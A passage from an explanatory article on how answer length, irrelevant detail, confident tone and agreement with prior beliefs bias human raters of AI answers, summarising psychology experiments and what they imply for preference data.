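The students' other ratings suggest that they took length more as a sign of expertise than of effort. They rated the speaker as more expert when he spoke at length, though this result was borderline. They did not rate the longer message higher on a combined score for how strong, convincing, fair and carefully thought out it was. If length had worked mainly by suggesting effort, the longer message should have seemed more carefully thought out.

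### Irrelevant detail

True but irrelevant statements can also make an answer longer. *Persuasive Features of Scientific Explanations* (Schoenherr and Thomson, 2021) describes an experiment in which participants judged explanations of human behaviour. Some explanations were good, and others were circular, only restating what they were supposed to explain. When the researchers added irrelevant facts about the brain, students found the explanations more believable, while experts tended to ignore the addition. A later study found a similar effect after allowing for what participants already believed.

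Schoenherr and Thomson suspect that facts about the brain may persuade by calling up a vivid picture. A large replication did not support the related claim that pictures of brain scans make an explanation more convincing. It used several groups of participants and several ways of presenting the material.

The brain facts also made the explanations longer, so the added length might explain why people preferred them. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins tested this in *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2015). People were more satisfied by longer explanations and by explanations with neuroscience, and each effect remained when the researchers accounted for the other. Jargon mattered little, since plain references to the brain worked about as well. This suggests that padding an AI answer with scientific-sounding facts makes it more appealing both because the facts sound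 scientific and because they add length. In the steak example, a paragraph on muscle proteins would probably make answer A more convincing even if it had nothing to do with whether juice escapes.

### What happens when trained markers read essays

Raters who work through a page of instructions are more like essay examiners than like students reading for course credit, because examiners are paid, train on sample essays and follow a written marking scheme.

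Human raters do give longer essays higher marks. In *Beyond Essay Length* (2004), Chodorow and Burstein studied a computer program that scored essays for TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. An early version of the program predicted human marks little better than essay length alone did. Reward models, which are also meant to reproduce human judgments, later showed a similar problem. The program's developers improved it by giving more weight to vocabulary and to whether the essay was on topic.

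Longer exam essays are often better, because candidates who know the language well can write more in the time allowed. To find out whether markers also reward length for its own sake, researchers need a separate measure of ability. Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues used one in *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* (2020), which analysed a large set of texts by language learners. Highly trained raters gave longer texts higher marks even after the analysis allowed for the writers' proficiency. That doesn't prove bias, because two equally proficient students can still differ in how fully they answer the question.

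The same paper reports an experiment in which trainee teachers gave length less weight than professional raters did. Training would probably reduce a preference for length if it were just a careless habit. The professionals may have learned that length is a good guide to quality in exam essays, or they may have been following a marking scheme that rewarded development and detail.

Length is a less reliable sign of quality in a chatbot's answer than in a student's essay. A student who fills three pages in half an hour has shown some command of the language, but a chatbot can produce three pages on anything, including things it gets wrong. Someone who learned to trust length by marking essays could therefore be misled when rating AI answers.

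### Longer explanations from an AI

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) directly tested the effect of length in AI answers. They recorded a model's answers to exam and trivia questions, then had the model explain each answer in different ways. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. A third kind gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". The researchers also varied how sure the model sounded.

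In these experiments, 179 Americans each saw 40 questions, with one explanation for each, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. They were more confident after long explanations than after short ones. The Bayes factor was 25, so the data were 25 times more likely if length made a difference than if it didn't. There was even stronger evidence that people were more confident after short explanations than after none.

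The researchers had fixed the answers in advance, so longer explanations could not make the answers more accurate. Nor did they help people spot the mistakes, which they could have done by exposing bad reasoning, for instance. In a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher rating about 54% of the time when people saw long explanations, and 57% when they saw no reasons. Guessing would give 50%. The difference between 54% and 57% may well be chance.

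The confidence expressed in an answer was more useful than its length. People trusted an answer less when its wording expressed uncertainty. When Steyvers and colleagues considered only answers whose wording matched the model's internal probability of being correct, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. So participants could use information about accuracy when the text contained it, but the extra length added little of that information.

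These results have limits. The long explanations gave reasons rather than pure padding, and it isn't foolish to trust an answer more when it comes with reasons. The participants also had little knowledge of their own. On the exam questions, they picked the same answer as the model 82% of the time, and when they chose a different one, they were right less often than the model. The models are now several generations old, and the researchers deliberately chose many questions that these models found hard, so only 50% to 63% of the answers were right. Readers of today's chatbots will see fewer wrong answers, but that doesn't mean length has become a better way to spot them.

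### Separating length from completeness

Together, these experiments make it likely that readers who can't judge the content put some trust in length itself. They don't show how much of the preference for long answers comes from this and how much from a reasonable wish for completeness. Wood and colleagues held the information nearly constant but tested few people. In most of the other experiments, the longer versions also contained more arguments or reasons. Existing preference data can't separate these two causes either, even where length predicts choices. Oprea and Bâra (2026) report in *Preference learning in shades of gray* that single features such as length had only weak effects in one widely used dataset.

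A better experiment would use three versions of each answer. The short version might make three correct and useful points in 100 words, the padded version the same three in 200 words, and the full version six in 200 words. People not involved in the rating would first list the points in each version to confirm that the padding added none. Raters who prefer the padded version to the short one are rewarding length, and raters who prefer the full version to the padded one are rewarding content. If they like the full version best but prefer the short one to the padded one, they want completeness and dislike padding.

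A fourth version could make three correct points and three false ones in 200 words. Raters who prefer it to the short version are letting length, or the appearance of completeness, outweigh accuracy. Someone who chooses answer A about the steak makes the same mistake.

If padding raised an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 55%, the experiment would need about 780 independent choices to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. In practice it would need more, because choices by the same rater are not independent. Researchers should also test raters both with and without time to look things up, since raters who can check the facts have less reason to rely on length.

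## Why are confident speakers believed, and when does confidence backfire?

Answer A about the steak states its mistake without hedging, while answer B hedges its correction with "probably". Steyvers and colleagues found that hedges like this make people trust an AI's answer less. When people treat a speaker's confidence as a sign that the speaker knows, psychologists call it the confidence heuristic.

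Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, trace the confidence heuristic to a 1995 paper by Thomas and McFadyen and divide it into two claims: people who know more express more confidence, and confident people are more persuasive. If only the second were true, confident speakers would persuade listeners regardless of what they knew. If both are true, expressing confidence is a quick way to pass on knowledge without explaining it.

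Thomas and McFadyen showed mathematically that people with shared interests and different information can reach the best joint decision by deferring to whoever sounds surer. In their example, two friends, Ava and Ben, are choosing between two restaurants. They want to eat together, and both would enjoy the better restaurant more. Ava's sister has eaten at both and much preferred one, while Ben knows nothing about either. Ava will probably sound surer, and Ben does well to give way even if she never mentions her sister.

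### What makes confidence worth following

The confidence heuristic depends on calibration, the match between how sure a source sounds and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated friend says "I'm 90% sure" a hundred times, they are right about ninety times.

Suppose two friends disagree about a yes-or-no question. One is 90% sure of her answer and the other is 60% sure of his. If both are well calibrated, have separate evidence, and had no reason to favour either answer beforehand, she is right about 86% of the time. But if she is right only 60% of the time when she says 90%, they are equally likely to be right. *Children's understanding of when a person's confidence and hesitancy is a cue to their credibility* describes calibration as a more reliable cue than confidence itself. Calibration is also harder to use, because a listener can hear confidence in a single sentence but needs a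 track record to judge calibration.

Shared interests matter because they give the speaker a reason to be honest. Pulford and colleagues give the example of a used-car dealer who promises that a car is good for another five years. The dealer probably knows more than the customer, but earns money from the sale whether or not the promise is true.

Competition for attention can have a similar effect. In *Neural computations underpinning the strategic management of influence in advice giving* (2017), 120 people advised a client on which of two urns held a coin. They expressed more confidence than their evidence justified, and exaggerated more when the client was ignoring them. If RLHF rewards answers for sounding sure, a chatbot's confident tone could become a poorer guide to accuracy, just as length can, without anyone intending it.

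### Two advisers with the same record

The best-known evidence that confidence persuades comes from *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004). In three experiments, college students compared two fictional financial advisers, one reasonably well calibrated and the other overconfident, who estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments. According to Wake Forest University, where Stone worked, two thirds said they would rather hire that adviser.

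In *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013), two advisers favored the same outcome for every stock, but the overconfident one expressed 15 percentage points more confidence, saying 80% where the other said 65%. Both were therefore right on 18 of the 24 stocks. Yet in the third experiment, the advisers' confidence affected how many correct judgments the students thought each had made.

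Sah and colleagues point out that this preference may not come from the heuristic alone. Whenever both advisers were right, the overconfident one was closer to the truth, so a stock-by-stock comparison would have favored that adviser 18 times and the other 6 times. To notice the overconfidence, a student had to work out that someone who is right 75% of the time should be about 75% sure on average. The students had little reason to work this out, since they made no predictions of their own and apparently had no money at stake.

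### Pairs in which only one person knew

Price and Stone chose how confident their advisers would sound, so their experiments couldn't test whether people who know more are more confident. Pulford and colleagues tested both this and whether confident people are believed more, by giving one member of a pair better evidence than the other.

In their first experiment, 56 students worked in pairs to pick a culprit from nine photographs. Each student had a composite picture of the culprit, like those the police make from witnesses' descriptions. One partner's composite closely resembled one of the photographs, and the other's resembled none. The partners had two minutes to talk but couldn't see each other's composites. Each earned 40p if both chose the culprit, 20p if they agreed on an innocent person, and nothing if they disagreed.

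The partner with the good composite prevailed on 61% of trials and the partner with the poor one on 32%, and they disagreed on the rest. In a pilot study, people working alone with the poor composites picked the culprit only 7% of the time. Students with the same composites picked the culprit 60% of the time after talking to a better-informed partner. Students also reported more confidence when they had the good composite, averaging 70 out of 100, compared with 57 when they had the poor one.

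Many pairs spent their two minutes comparing ears and eyebrows, so the next experiment used a task with less to discuss. Eighty-two students decided which of two shapes was closer in size to a third. One partner saw a third shape that made the answer fairly clear, while the other saw one midway between the two. The better-informed partner prevailed on 86% of trials and the other on 8%. A final experiment with 78 students gave almost the same result, at 85% and 10%.

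Half the pairs in the final experiment talked face to face and half sent text messages from separate rooms, which made no detectable difference, so confidence can apparently come across in writing. Timing may have been part of the signal, since the better-informed partner suggested an answer first on 73% of trials. People who suggested answers first more often also prevailed more often, whether their evidence was strong or weak. Speed is easy to fake, and *Confidence signalling aids deception in strategic interactions* (2025) examines games in which players might profit from doing so. Raters who see two finished answers side by side can't observe timing and have to judge confidence from the wording alone.

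These experiments are good evidence that the better-informed partner tends to prevail when both partners want the same thing. They show less clearly that confidence is the reason, because the researchers varied what people knew but let them express it however they liked. The payments also encouraged people to give way, because a student who had no idea which shape was closer would earn something by agreeing with a partner and nothing by holding out. Knowledge didn't always decide the outcome. In the final experiment, more dominant students were more persuasive when their evidence was weak, although the researchers tested many personality traits and this result could be chance.

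### Who listens to a confident stranger

A rater who knows the subject can weigh their own opinion against the tone of an answer. Gradassi, van den Bos and Molleman (2026), in *Own and others' confidence in social information use*, studied how a person's own confidence combines with someone else's. In the first of two experiments, 203 Americans saw a picture of 50 to 100 animals for six seconds. They estimated the number and rated their confidence, then saw another person's estimate and confidence and could revise their own. Accurate estimates earned a bonus, but participants didn't learn how accurate they had been until the end.

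The researchers measured how far people moved towards the other estimate:

s = (E2 − E1) / (X − E1)

Here E1 is a person's first estimate, X is the other person's, and E2 is the revised one. Someone who starts at 60, sees an estimate of 72 and moves to 66 has an *s* of 6/12, or 0.5, meaning they weighted both estimates equally. *s* is 0 if they ignore the other person's estimate and 1 if they adopt it.

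The average *s* was 0.37, so people usually gave more weight to their own estimate. This is common in such experiments and usually a mistake, because the average of two equally good estimates tends to be more accurate than either. A confident peer had the most influence on people who were unsure. Their *s* averaged 0.50 with a confident peer, 0.12 higher than with a hesitant one. For people who were sure, the difference was only 0.05. In the example, an unsure person who started at 60 would move to 66 for a confident peer and to between 64 and 65 for a hesitant one.

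In the second experiment, 213 Americans predicted state results in the week before the 2020 presidential election. The pattern was the same but weaker. A confident peer raised *s* by 0.08, to an average of 0.37, among people who were unsure, and by 0.05 among those who were sure. In both experiments, the peers' estimates and confidence ratings were real, and the peers had no reason to exaggerate to the participants.

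If the same holds for AI answers, a confident tone will influence raters most on questions they can neither answer nor check. The effect could be larger than in these experiments, because participants had already committed to an estimate, whereas a rater who knows nothing about tax law starts with no opinion on a tax question. It could also be smaller, because several paragraphs of reasons give a rater more to judge than a number does. A question that is hard for one rater is often hard for most of them, so raters would share a bias towards the more confident answer on those questions.

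### What happens when people can check

Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues argue that people presume a speaker is well calibrated until they have evidence to the contrary. In one of their experiments, summarised by Stanciu and Fiser (2022) in *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers or take their confidence at face value?*, people read about witnesses in a court trial. They found a confident witness more credible than a hesitant one when the testimony was correct or when they couldn't tell whether it was. When the testimony turned out to be wrong, they found the confident witness less credible than the hesitant one, who had at least signalled doubt.

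Sah and colleagues tested this with prizes for accuracy. In their second experiment, 377 people, mostly students, guessed the weights of five strangers from head-and-shoulders photographs. Participants then received advice from someone who had supposedly seen full-length pictures. The adviser named a ten-pound range and was either about 95% or about 30% sure of it. Advisers were either right every time or wrong every time.

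One group learned after each photograph whether the adviser had been right, and another never found out. A third group could buy this information for one lottery ticket, when the most they could earn on a photograph was two. The researchers measured persuasion in almost the same way as Gradassi and colleagues' *s*:

| Feedback on the adviser | Average movement towards a confident adviser | Average movement towards an unsure adviser |
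|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 |

When feedback was free, people responded mainly to whether the adviser had been right, and the difference between confident and unsure advisers could easily be due to chance. People rated accurate advisers about equally credible whether they were confident (4.41) or unsure (4.27), but they rated inaccurate advisers a good deal less credible if they were confident (2.39) than if they were unsure (2.98).

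Without feedback, people moved much further towards the confident adviser, even one who was always wrong. This was partly reasonable, because an adviser who is only 30% sure of a range is admitting that the true weight probably lies outside it, and people should rely less on that advice. People also could not have known that confidence was unrelated to accuracy in this experiment.

The results for the third group may matter most for raters, who can often look something up but lose time doing so. On average, people bought feedback on an unsure adviser 1.58 times out of five, and on a confident one only 0.63 times. Raters may therefore be both more likely to believe a confident answer and less likely to check it. Raters who look up whether searing keeps the juices in will find that answer B is right. But B's "probably" is what prompts them to look, and a rater who is satisfied with A's flat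 statement may never check.

People may not learn to correct for how confident someone sounds, even after seeing a long record of that person's right and wrong answers. Stanciu and Fiser had 60 people watch pairs of fictitious players guess where an alien was hidden. Over 120 rounds, participants saw each player's guess and confidence, followed by the right answer. They then bet on new rounds in which the two players disagreed.

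In the main test, both players were right equally often, but one was well calibrated and the other was consistently underconfident or overconfident. To bet well, participants had to adjust the miscalibrated player's stated confidence by about 15 points before comparing the two. But they didn't give the underconfident player extra credit, and on average they took the overconfident player's confidence at face value, though individuals varied widely. When two players sounded equally sure and one was right more often, participants did favour the more accurate one. It seems easier to learn who is more accurate than to learn how to adjust for a particular person's overconfidence or underconfidence.

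Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, found a similar weakness among 89 people who judged the direction of moving dots with help from seven artificial advisers. Participants adapted to how accurate and how well calibrated each adviser was, but benefited much less from the advice than they could have, even when the researchers described the adviser's record to them. This was partly because they put too much weight on their own judgment and confidence, as participants had in Gradassi and colleagues' experiments.

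### An unsure speaker or an uncertain fact

A speaker can be confident that a matter is uncertain, as a weather forecaster is when giving a 60% chance of rain. This differs from the self-doubt that has so far seemed to put speakers at a disadvantage when listeners can't check them. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) separated self-doubt from uncertainty about the matter itself in 11 studies with 4,806 participants, who mostly received advice about upcoming sports games.

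Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) reports that advisers who began "I am not sure, but I think" got worse ratings than those who said that the Chicago Cubs would win. Advisers who gave the Cubs a 57% chance, called them "more likely" to win, or predicted a range of points were rated as highly as those who sounded certain, and sometimes higher. When participants had to choose between two advisers, most chose the one who gave uncertain advice.

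The one exception was that participants disliked it when an otherwise confident adviser added "probably". Answer B hedges in this way, and on this evidence it might have lost less by giving a number.

Small differences in wording may affect credibility even among expressions of certainty. *"I am certain" is less credible than "It is certain"* (2024) states its finding in its title. The first phrase describes the speaker's state of mind and the second describes the world, so the result fits the idea that people respond differently to a speaker's doubts than to doubts about the facts.

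Ratings of an adviser don't show whether people follow the advice. Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied…*, tested whether they do in 12 further studies with 17,615 people. In a typical study, football fans predicted the total points in a game and then saw a statistical model's prediction. Some saw only the model's best guess, such as 45 points, while others also saw that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. The fans then chose whether to submit their own prediction or the model's, with a bonus for accuracy.

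Adding the range made people about 3 percentage points more likely to choose the advice. They chose it more often with the range in 11 of the 12 studies, but the difference was statistically significant in only five of the ten studies about sport. The benefit is very small, but if people disliked uncertainty itself, the range should have made them less likely to follow the advice.

Most of these studies concerned future events, which nobody can credibly claim to be certain about. Whether searing holds in the juices is a different kind of question, because somebody could know the answer. In a conference talk, Rude (2023) predicted that experts would seem more credible when they gave exact figures for knowable matters and ranges for matters of chance. One of Gaertig and Simmons' later studies is some evidence against the prediction about exact figures. Participants estimated facts that were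 already settled, such as how many earlier survey respondents preferred politics to sports, and being given a range still didn't put them off.

Readers also differ in how they interpret confidence. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, used the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose puzzles each have a tempting wrong answer. People who scored low took high confidence as a sign of expertise. Those who scored high tended to see it as a sign of incompetence and rated moderately confident forecasters as more expert, unless the situation itself made the outcome look nearly certain.

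Thoughtful raters may still be prone to the heuristic. Price and Stone found signs that students who said they enjoyed thinking were more likely to prefer the overconfident adviser. The two results can both be right, because enjoying thinking is different from being good at resisting a tempting answer. But they leave it unclear which raters a company should choose to reduce this bias.

Palmeira and Heath also found that forecasters seemed more expert when their confidence varied from one prediction to the next, even if they were less confident on average. A forecaster who is sure of some predictions and doubtful about others appears to know which ones are reliable. Answer B varies its confidence in a similar way, recommending a hot pan without reservation and hedging only about the juices.

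### When the surer answer should win

Raters who can check an answer should ignore its tone and judge its content. Otherwise, it makes sense to choose the more confident of two conflicting answers if confident answers to that kind of question have usually been right. The reliability of confidence as a sign of correctness, called its cue validity, may be high for arithmetic and low for medical advice. A company needs to measure it again after each round of training that rewards a confident tone.

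When two answers reach the same conclusion and differ only in how confidently they state it, the better one is the one whose confidence matches the evidence. A rater should prefer "Water is made of hydrogen and oxygen" to "I think water is made of hydrogen and oxygen", and should prefer a forecast of next year's house prices that gives a range to one that gives a single figure.

The experiments suggest that raters will come close to this when they quickly find out who was right, or when a question is obviously uncertain and the cautious answer gives a range or a probability. When looking up the facts would take time, they are likely to favor a confident mistake over a correct answer that opens with "I'm not sure", at least if they read confidence as these mostly American and British participants did.

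## Why do people think those who agree with them are more accurate?

A rater who already believes that searing seals in the juices will probably prefer answer A because it matches what they would have said. This is an agreement effect, in which people rate a source or argument more highly because it matches their own view. Psychologists usually discuss it as confirmation bias, a term that covers several habits, not all of which matter when someone is rating AI answers.

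### Seeking, judging and enjoying agreement

Some people seek out sources likely to agree with them, such as a newspaper that supports their party. Psychologists call this selective exposure. People may also be less critical of arguments they agree with, so someone who reads two newspapers finds fault mainly with the one that opposes their views. And people may enjoy hearing that they were right, which could make an answer more pleasant without making it more believable.

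In *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, Jaquiery and Yeung (2024) see moderate evidence that people seek out sources that agree with them, but poor evidence that people avoid sources that disagree. For the first claim, they cite *Feeling validated versus being correct*, a 2009 meta-analysis by Hart, Albarracín and colleagues. The evidence for both habits comes more from artificial tasks than from studies of what people read and watch in everyday life.

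Raters have little chance to seek out sources that agree with them, because the company supplies both answers. Selective exposure could still affect what they look up, for example if they search for "why searing seals in juices" instead of "does searing seal in juices". But the main question is how raters judge an answer that agrees with them and one that disagrees. The enjoyment of being agreed with probably has the most effect on raters who wrote the question themselves.

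### When agreement is a good sign

Imagine a judge who gets 70% of true-or-false questions right. She has two advisers, one who is right 80% of the time and one who is right 60% of the time, but she never learns the correct answers. Suppose everyone's mistakes are independent, so an adviser is no more likely to be wrong on questions the judge gets wrong than on the others.

She and an adviser agree when both are right or both are wrong. Pescetelli and Yeung (2019), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, give the formula:

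agreement = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

*a* is the judge's accuracy and *b* is the adviser's. The chance of agreeing with the judge is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 62%, for the better adviser and 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 54%, for the worse one. The judge can therefore work out who is better by counting how often each one agrees with her.

The signal is weak, because a 20-point gap in accuracy produces only an 8-point gap in agreement. If the judge were only guessing, she would agree with both advisers half the time and learn nothing about which is better. If she were right only 40% of the time, she would agree with the better adviser on 44% of questions and with the worse one on 48%. People can do worse than guessing on questions where they hold a common misconception, so agreement misleads them there. They are unlikely to notice, because the worse adviser seems right to them more often.

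Suppose a rater must choose between two contradictory answers, one of which is right. If the rater always picks the one that matches their own belief, they will be right exactly as often as their beliefs are. This works well for someone who is right about 90% of such questions and badly for someone who is right about 40%. Either way, the company collecting the ratings learns only what its raters already thought.

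Agreement is also less informative when people tend to make the same mistakes. Two cooks who learned from the same book will agree about searing whether or not the book is right. Chatbots learn from text that people wrote, including text that repeats popular errors, so their mistakes are probably not independent of their raters'.

### Whom people trust when nobody tells them the answer

Pescetelli and Yeung tested whether people use agreement this way. In three experiments, participants saw two boxes of dots for about a sixth of a second, decided which contained more, and said how sure they were. They then heard a recorded adviser's opinion and gave a final answer. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that everyone's first answers were right about 71% of the time. About half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, while the rest got no feedback on individual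 answers.

In the first experiment, with 46 participants, the advisers' mistakes were independent of the participants'. Participants trusted the accurate advisers more than the inaccurate ones, and feedback made no reliable difference. As in the example of the judge, people could apparently learn who was accurate without seeing the correct answers.

The second experiment, with another 46 people, separated agreement from accuracy. Two advisers were right about 80% of the time and two about 60%. In each pair, one adviser agreed with the participant on about 80% of trials and the other on about 60%. The less accurate adviser who agreed more often had to share many of the participant's mistakes, agreeing on 83% of the trials that the participant got wrong and 79% of those that the participant got right. This adviser's agreement was therefore a slight sign that the participant had made a mistake.

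Without feedback, people gave higher trust ratings to advisers who agreed with them more often, and the ratings showed no effect of accuracy. Even people who got feedback rated these advisers somewhat higher than equally accurate ones who disagreed more. Accuracy affected people's answers more than their ratings. Even without feedback, accurate advisers influenced people's final answers and confidence slightly more than inaccurate ones did, though agreement had a larger effect.

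Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people could sense an adviser's accuracy by weighting agreement by their own confidence. If a judge is 95% sure and the adviser disagrees, the adviser is probably wrong, but if she was almost guessing, the disagreement is only weak evidence about the adviser. This works better than simply counting agreements. Even a perfect adviser would agree with a 70%-accurate judge only 70% of the time, so a judge who treated the agreement rate as the adviser's accuracy would rate that adviser no better than herself. A judge who also considers her confidence can notice that the adviser almost always agrees when she is sure and differs mainly when she isn't.

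The analysis of the third experiment included 48 people. All the advisers were right about 70% of the time and agreed with participants on about 58% of trials, but they differed in when they agreed. When participants were right, one adviser agreed with them 80% of the time if the participants felt sure and 60% if they felt unsure. Another did the reverse, and a neutral adviser agreed 70% of the time either way. Without feedback, participants trusted the adviser who backed their confident answers more than the neutral one (*d* = 0.98). With feedback, they preferred the adviser who backed them when they felt unsure, which is when support is most useful, to the one who backed their confident answers.

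The groups were small, and the difference in trust between those two advisers when participants got no feedback could be due to chance. Still, the results suggest that raters who don't look anything up will be most impressed by agreement on the points they feel surest about. That is harmless if their confidence is well founded, but people can feel as sure of a popular myth as they do of a fact.

### Choosing between agreement and accuracy

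Jaquiery and Yeung asked whether people also choose to hear from advisers who agree with them. In nine experiments, with 360 people in the analysis, participants received advice from two computer-generated advisers in turn, then chose which one to consult on each new trial. Some participants judged dots, while others dated events such as the first four-minute mile. The table shows how often they chose the adviser named first in each row. An asterisk marks figures that were not reliably different from 50%.

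| Advisers on offer | Dots, no feedback | Dates, no feedback | Dates, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate or less accurate | 57% | 45%* | 67% |
| More agreeable or less agreeable | 61% | 63% | 52%* |
| Agreeable or accurate | 46%* | 51%* | 17% |

Without feedback, people preferred the adviser who agreed with them more often. But when they chose between an agreeable adviser and an accurate one, they showed no consistent preference, contrary to what Jaquiery and Yeung had expected. Individual choices ranged from always picking the agreeable adviser to always picking the accurate one, so the average may combine strong, opposite preferences. Or people may not have been able to tell which adviser was better and picked a favourite for no particular reason.

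With feedback, participants chose the accurate adviser 83% of the time. This is good evidence that people don't keep favoring advisers who agree with them when they can see who is right. The evidence that feedback removes the preference for an adviser who agrees more often is weaker, because the drop from 63% to 52% could be due to chance.

The formula for agreement helps to explain why people who dated events without feedback didn't favour the more accurate adviser. They got only 59% of the questions right, so the better adviser agreed with them about 55% of the time and the worse one about 52%. Over only 15 trials with each adviser, the better one would agree more often in only about 51 cases out of 100. In the experiment with dots, where the gap was wider and people had 60 trials with each adviser, it would do so in about 80 cases out of 100. A rater who sees a handful of answers from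 each model is unlikely to learn which is more accurate from how often each agrees with them.

### Judging evidence from the other side

*Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) studied 48 Stanford students with strong views on capital punishment, half of whom supported it and half of whom opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. The researchers varied which method went with which conclusion, so a general preference for one method can't explain the results.

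Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the experiment with 118 people online and set their results beside the originals. Both sides thought the study that agreed with them was better. The table shows by how many points, on a scale from −8 to 8:

| Rating | Original students | Online replication |
|---|---|---|
| How well the researchers did the study, supporters | 3.1 | 3.2 |
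| How well the researchers did the study, opponents | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| How convincing it was, supporters | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| How convincing it was, opponents | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Lord and colleagues also concluded that the mixed evidence had pushed the two sides further apart, but this conclusion looks wrong. Their experiment had no comparison group and relied on students' own estimates of how much their views had changed. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that measured people's views before and after has found the sides moving apart. When Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people to receive different amounts of evidence for and against capital punishment, people tended to move towards the evidence, whichever side they had started on. Across three large survey experiments, they found no sign that unwelcome evidence backfires.

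Greitemeyer (2014), in *I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, found the same combination of biased ratings and ordinary learning. He had 662 students read summaries of two invented studies of violent video games, one finding that the games increase aggression and the other finding no effect. On a scale from 1 to 7, ratings from students who already believed in the effect averaged 4.71 for the first study and 3.21 for the second. Sceptics' ratings averaged 3.36 and 4.15. Both groups said they had become slightly more convinced of their own view. But when Greitemeyer asked again what they believed, the gap between the groups had shrunk from about 3.4 points to 2.7 on an 11-point scale. Some of this change may not be learning, because people who give extreme answers tend to give less extreme ones the second time, and the study had no comparison group.

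This kind of learning may therefore not show up in preference data. Someone who is sure that searing seals in the juices may become a little less sure after reading answer B but still choose A.

People may also give lower ratings to arguments they disagree with because they examine them more closely. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) reports two experiments in which people spent longer on arguments that went against their beliefs, tried harder to refute them, and judged them weaker. This extra effort could help raters if they use it to look up the facts. But raters who only search their memory for objections to answer B will probably recall claims they have heard in favour of searing.

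### Belief against the quality of an argument

These experiments used studies of roughly equal quality, but raters often see answers that differ in quality. An agreement effect would do little harm if raters usually preferred the better argument anyway. *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality* (Deans-Browne and Singmann, 2025) compared the effects of prior belief and argument quality. Participants said how much they believed claims such as "Abortion should be legal", then rated an argument about each one. Good arguments gave strong evidence, while bad ones had flaws such as circular reasoning or an appeal to popularity.

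Hedrih (2025), in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*, reports that people rated good arguments higher, but in the first experiment their beliefs affected the ratings roughly three times as much as argument quality did. The second experiment gave similar results even when people rated the arguments before stating their beliefs, so being reminded of their opinions didn't cause the effect.

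A related experiment by the same research group shows how agreement could affect a choice between two answers. Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024), in *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*, had 152 Americans rate arguments on a six-point scale. Good arguments scored 1.45 points more than those that relied on an endorsement from a famous person or an organisation. Among people at either end of the belief scale, an argument for their own side scored about 1.95 points more than one against it.

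If such a person compares a good argument against their view with an appeal to authority in favour of it, and nothing else differs, they should rate the appeal to authority about half a point higher. For someone only one step from the middle of the belief scale, agreement adds about 0.65 points, so they should rate the good argument 0.8 points higher. Whether belief outweighs quality therefore depends on how strongly people hold the belief, and also on how bad the researchers made the bad arguments. Most people probably care less about meat juices than about abortion, so a good explanation should be more likely to change their choice about meat juices.

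People with strong views could still tell good arguments from bad ones. Deans-Browne and colleagues found no sign that quality had less effect on how people judged arguments they agreed or disagreed with. Belief seems to raise or lower people's ratings without making them ignore evidence.

The clearest demonstration of bias came from arguments that contradicted themselves. In Deans-Browne and Singmann's third experiment, as Hedrih describes it, the left-leaning and right-leaning versions of these arguments used essentially the same sentences in a different order, with opposite conclusions. Both left-leaning and right-leaning participants gave higher ratings to the version that matched their own politics. The participants in all this work were online volunteers judging American political topics, and the one replication that FORRT records comes from the same research group.

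Agreement can also make a source seem more expert. In Zaleskiewicz, Gasiorowska and colleagues' *Lay Evaluation of Financial Experts* (2016), people who liked a financial product saw consultants who recommended it as more authoritative, while people who disliked it tended to see consultants who advised against it that way.

In an earlier experiment in the same series, 144 Polish adults read about a couple deciding whether to take out a mortgage. On a six-point scale of authority, they rated an adviser who opposed the mortgage 2.85 and one who recommended a small loan 3.69. That difference was about twice as large as the effect of an adviser having 15 years of experience rather than one. Zaleskiewicz and colleagues first interpreted it as a preference for advisers who recommend action, but later suspected that it was partly a preference for advisers who agreed with the participants. A chatbot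 that recommends what the user already wants to do may similarly seem more knowledgeable.

It is less clear how much of this comes from the pleasure of being right. Greitemeyer's study tests this indirectly, because people who often play violent games have a personal reason to dislike the idea that such games make players aggressive. Once the analysis controlled for belief, playing was only about a seventh as strongly linked to people's ratings as belief was, and even that link could be due to chance. This suggests that people mostly favoured the study they found plausible, not the one that flattered them. But playing may also have shaped their beliefs, which would make self-image seem less important than it was.

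### When doubt is reasonable

Some psychologists and philosophers argue that much of this is not a bias. If someone says the Moon is made of cheese, it is sensible to doubt both the statement and the speaker. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments…*, cite a model by Hahn and Oaksford in which prior beliefs should have a sizeable effect on how good an argument seems. The model is Bayesian, meaning it uses the standard rule of probability for revising beliefs in light of evidence.

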